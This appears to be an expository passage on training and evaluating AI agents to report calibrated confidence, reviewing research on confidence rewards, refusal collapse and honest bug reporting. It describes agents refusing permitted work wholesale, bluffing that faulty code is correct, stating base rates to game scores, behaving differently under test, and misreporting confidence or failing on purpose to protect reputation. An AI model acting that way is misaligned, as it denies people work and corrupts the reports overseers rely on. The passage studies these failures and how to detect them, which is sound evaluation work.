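An agent may take many correct steps in a run that fails, so rewarding confidence in each step would not teach it to predict the result. Hathidara, in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, instead compared the confidence at every step with the eventual outcome of the run. The reward for a step is

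r = w₁ · [1 − (c − Y)²] + w₂ · 4c(1 − c) + w₃ · e

Y is 1 if the run eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails, and e is 1 if the agent gives its confidence in a readable form. The middle term discourages reports of exactly 0 or 1. In one version for live agents, the weights were 1, 0.1 and 0.2. The agent attempts each task six times, and training reinforces steps according to

A = (Y − Ȳ) + (r − r̄)

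where Ȳ and r̄ are the averages over the six attempts. The agent therefore gets credit for completing the task as well as for predicting the outcome.

As a side effect of the middle term, an agent no longer scores best by reporting its true probability of success. With these weights, an agent whose probability is p scores best by reporting (p + 0.2) / 1.4. At the untrained agent's 5.7% success rate per step, that is 0.18, and the agent trained with this version reported an average confidence of 0.16. The formula preserves the order of the estimates, but a company would have to recalibrate them before using them as probabilities.

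Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct offline, on recorded runs from household simulations (ALFWorld), text adventure games (TextWorld) and a simulated shop (WebShop). The last column of the table shows a predictor that uses only the step number and the length of the agent's output.

| Environment | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | Step number and length only |
|---|---|---|---|
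| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

After training, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence led to success about 4.3 times as often as the average step. But in two of the three environments, the simple predictor, which didn't use the agent's confidence, did better. Training still improved the confidence scores. After Hathidara removed the part that step number and length could explain, the AUROC was 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, up from close to 0.5 in all three environments. Some of the original gain came from formatting, because the untrained agent often left out the confidence number. The WebShop result is also based on only about 20 successful steps.

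The choice of confidence reward made little difference to AUROC in WebShop, where six versions scored between 0.82 and 0.88. One of them used the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, which rewards exaggeration, so its good AUROC does not make it a safe choice.

Hathidara then trained the agent online, on its own attempts at ALFWorld tasks. Across four versions of the reward, ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the agent completed 19% to 20% of its tasks, about as many as before. The Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. A constant estimate equal to the success rate would have scored about the same, so most of this improvement came from learning that successful steps are rare.

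The first three steps of each run gave better evidence of a new ability. The pooled AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for an agent rewarded only for completing tasks and giving its confidence in the right format. Among the tenth of these steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

The agent mainly got better at recognising hard tasks. Training did not significantly improve how well its confidence in the first three steps separated successful from failed attempts at the same task. The AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards. The reward may explain this. If all six attempts at a task fail, training lowers the agent's confidence on that task from the first step onward, but there is no successful attempt to compare with the failures.

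A live test in TextWorld did show an early gain in telling good attempts from bad ones, but Hathidara could not separate the effect of the confidence reward from that of giving the confidence number more consistently. A 14-billion-parameter model also improved slightly on ALFWorld, from 0.697 to 0.729, although the difference could be due to chance. These are small models in simple text environments, and each live version had only one training run, so the results are weak evidence of how a frontier model would respond on software repairs.

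### When rewards for refusing or warning go wrong

Penalizing errors is a sensible way to grade a finished agent, but during training it can teach the agent to refuse everything. Suppose the agent has a 0.9 chance of answering correctly on half of the training questions and a 0.2 chance on the other half, with 1 point for a correct answer and a penalty of 4.5 for an error. Answering everything earns an average of −1.475 per question, refusing everything earns 0, and answering only the easy half earns 0.225. If the agent stops answering altogether, its average reward rises from −1.475 to 0, which a developer might mistake for learning.

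Che and colleagues produced this collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. On 500 questions that the model could usually answer, its median probability of attempting an answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. A larger model collapsed just as quickly and stayed that way for about 6,000 steps before recovering.

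This happened because a model doesn't learn a separate refusal rule for every question. Losses on hard questions made the model more likely to refuse any question, including easy ones. Once it hardly ever answered, it got almost no rewards that could correct the mistake. A common safeguard that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour did not help, because its effect also faded as the chance of an answer approached zero. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions in a control run, the model kept answering the easy ones.

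Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every training question and report its confidence, then applying the refusal threshold only after training. In the smaller model, this raised the share of questions it would answer from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state, so they did not test whether its stated confidence would improve too.

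*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) keeps refusal in training but adjusts its reward. The method first estimates how often a search agent can answer each question, then gives a larger reward for refusing questions the agent usually gets wrong. It lowers this reward if the agent refuses more often than expected.

Warnings about faulty work need a similarly careful balance. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to judge whether a program was correct or had a bug. The verdict "correct" earned b without any check, because tests can miss bugs. The verdict "buggy" earned r, but only if the model also gave an input on which the program really failed. On a faulty program, calling it correct is a bluff that always pays. If the model can find a valid input with probability p, the honest verdict pays more when

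p · r / b > 1

With p at 0.7 and b at 1, r has to exceed about 1.43. Most training runs well below this threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time, and no run above it did. Setting r very high caused the opposite problem. When p · r / b was 3, two coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy. When it was 2, they judged correct programs about as well as before training.

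An agent that reports a billing repair as finished is in a similar position if its reward depends on tests that miss some faults. Its developer could give a larger reward for warnings that a reviewer confirms, but too large a bonus would produce false warnings. The order of training also matters. On logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov began with a generous reward for honest verdicts and later cut it to slightly below the threshold. The model stayed at least 67% honest in three runs, whereas runs that used the lower reward from the start ended at no more than 47% honest.

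### Raising the score without the ability

An agent's score can improve in several ways without the agent getting better at judging its own work. Training or a developer's choice of tests can cause this even if the agent doesn't intend it.

| How the score rises | What looks better | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refuses widely | Fewer wrong attempts | Its success rate when made to attempt the tasks it declined |
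| It states the base rate every time | ECE | AUROC, and its Brier score beside that of a constant estimate |
| It asks needless questions | Share of missing information found | Precision, and its success rate when nobody answers |
| It gets easy tasks | Success rate and pooled AUROC | Results on a fixed set of tasks, separated by difficulty |
| It behaves differently under test | Any measure | The same measure on ordinary work, and tests that look like ordinary work |

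To check whether an agent declines too much, a company can randomly choose 20 of the repairs it declined and make it attempt them in a copy of the billing system. If it completes 17, it has probably been declining many repairs whose chance of success was above the 0.68 threshold. Counting refusals would not show this, because an agent that declines 40 repairs in 100 may be right to decline all of them. Failures in this test should not lower the agent's score, since it didn't choose to attempt these repairs.

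An agent that always states its base rate is easy to recognise, because its AUROC is exactly 0.50. An agent that mostly repeats the base rate but occasionally adjusts it is harder to spot, so an evaluator should check whether its Brier score beats that of the constant estimate by more than chance would explain.

Precision and tasks with no missing information, both described earlier, expose needless questions. Another check is to repeat a task several times and answer each of the agent's questions by telling it to use its own judgment. If it succeeds as often as it does with real answers, the questions were not worth the interruption. A single run can be unfair to an agent that asks about a real choice and then happens to guess correctly.

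Adding easy tasks can raise an agent's AUROC as well as its success rate. Suppose an agent completes 30 of 100 hard repairs and gives every one a confidence of 0.3, for an AUROC of 0.50. Adding 100 trivial repairs, all completed with a confidence of 1, raises the pooled AUROC to 0.88, although the agent still cannot tell which hard repairs will succeed. Its AUROC on the hard repairs is still 0.50, and AUROC cannot be calculated for the trivial ones because none failed. If the agent chooses its own work, the company should also report the share of offered tasks the agent accepted, and test it on some that it avoided.

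A difference in flagging rates between tests and daily work is harder to interpret. Suppose an agent flags 80% of its failures in a test, but audits find that it flags only 40% in daily use. The agent may have responded to signs that it was being tested, or the problems in daily work may be harder to notice. To find out which, an evaluator can take 100 past repairs and present a random half with the usual test instructions and the other half exactly as they would arrive from staff. The two halves should be similar in difficulty, so a large difference in flagging rates would probably come from the presentation.

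Models respond to scoring information in a prompt. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, they declined more questions when the prompt offered more credit for declining. This is desirable when the stated stakes are real. But if a test prompt states how serious mistakes are, the results will be misleading about how the agent behaves for a company whose prompts leave that out.

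### Deliberate misreporting

An agent misreports deliberately when it gives a signal that differs from its own best estimate in order to influence what people do. This is a separate problem because trust scoring relies on the agent trying to give honest signals, even if it does so badly. If an honest agent's estimates are consistently 0.2 too high, an evaluator can subtract 0.2, but this correction would fail for an agent that raised its estimates only when it wanted a particular job.

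*The Confidence Game* (2026) models an agent that repeatedly reports its confidence to a user, who learns about the agent's honesty and ability from the results. The agent may exaggerate its confidence so that the user accepts its work. It may also have a reason to understate its confidence when it expects the work to fail. If the user then rejects the work, nobody finds out whether it would have failed, which protects the agent's reputation for ability.

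An agent can game the Brier score if a company records results only for the work it accepts. Suppose the company lets an agent attempt a repair only when the agent reports at least a 0.68 chance of success. An agent with a 0.7 chance expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports honestly, but none if it reports 0.6 and the repair goes to an engineer. The Brier score is no longer proper, because the report determines whether a result gets scored. The company can restore the incentive to report honestly by running a random tenth of the rejected repairs in a copy of the system and counting each result ten times. Reporting 0.6 would then have an expected penalty of 0.22, slightly more than the 0.21 for an honest report.

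Even a proper score is a weak deterrent if the agent gains something else by misreporting. If an agent has a 0.5 chance of success but reports 0.7 to get the job, its expected penalty rises by only 0.04. Giving agents more access for good scores may strengthen the incentive to misreport.

False confidence alone is not evidence of intent. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that models from four open families reported higher confidence when they made up facts than when they answered correctly. The AUROC of their reported confidence was 0.28 to 0.36, below the 0.5 expected by chance. Reversing the order of the estimates would have raised it to 0.64 to 0.72, so the reports contained information, but users who took them at face value would have trusted the wrong answers. The models may have lacked good access to their own uncertainty.

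Evidence from inside a model can help distinguish a mistake from a bluff. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, the researchers deliberately rewarded a model for giving a false verdict on logic puzzles, and it learned to do so almost every time. A simple classifier, fitted to the model's internal state before that training, could still recover the correct verdict afterwards. The experiment shows that training can make a model's answers differ from what it represents internally, but not that agents commonly plan to deceive.

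A company that can't inspect a model's internals can compare the agent's confidence estimates under different incentives. In some runs, it could tell the agent that a low estimate will send the repair to an engineer, and in others that the agent will do the repair whatever it reports. An honest estimate should be about the same in both. The company should also compare actual success rates, because an agent made to attempt the repair could fail on purpose to appear less capable. Similar results would suggest that the tested incentives don't distort the agent's estimates, but it might still misreport for a reason the company had not thought of.

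### Keeping the test separate from the training

Developers can fit an agent to a test without training it on the test's tasks. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that developers effectively optimise benchmark scores whenever they use those scores to choose data, model designs or training methods. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of an agent, each with a true success rate of 70%, on the same 100 tasks. If their results vary independently, the best version will score about 78% on average. Its expected score on new tasks is still 70%.

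An evaluator should therefore use separate tasks for training the agent, choosing between versions, and calculating the reported score. In the harness search described earlier, the harness rewarded only for refusals improved on the tasks used to select it but not on new ones. The tasks used for the reported score should differ from the others in more than wording, since an agent may have learned how to fix a billing fault from a near-copy in its training data. If developers see the results and change the agent in response, the evaluator needs new tasks for the next report.

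Training on the reported score also reinforces any fault in its formula or grading. In the τ²-bench tasks where doing nothing counts as success, an agent could learn to do nothing and report a confidence of 1. Its success rate, Brier score and calibration would look excellent, and held-out tasks with the same grading fault would not reveal the problem. A developer can still train with a Brier reward, but the evaluator should check the results on independently graded tasks and with measures the reward did not include, such as the success rate on tasks the agent declined.

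The evaluator should also choose the main measure before seeing any results. Hathidara reports about 100 comparisons between trained and untrained agents. At the 95% level, about five would look significant by chance even if training had no effect. His main measure, chosen in advance, was the agent's ability to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task during the first three steps. None of the four reward versions met the standard for that measure on ALFWorld, and improvements on other measures could not make up for that.
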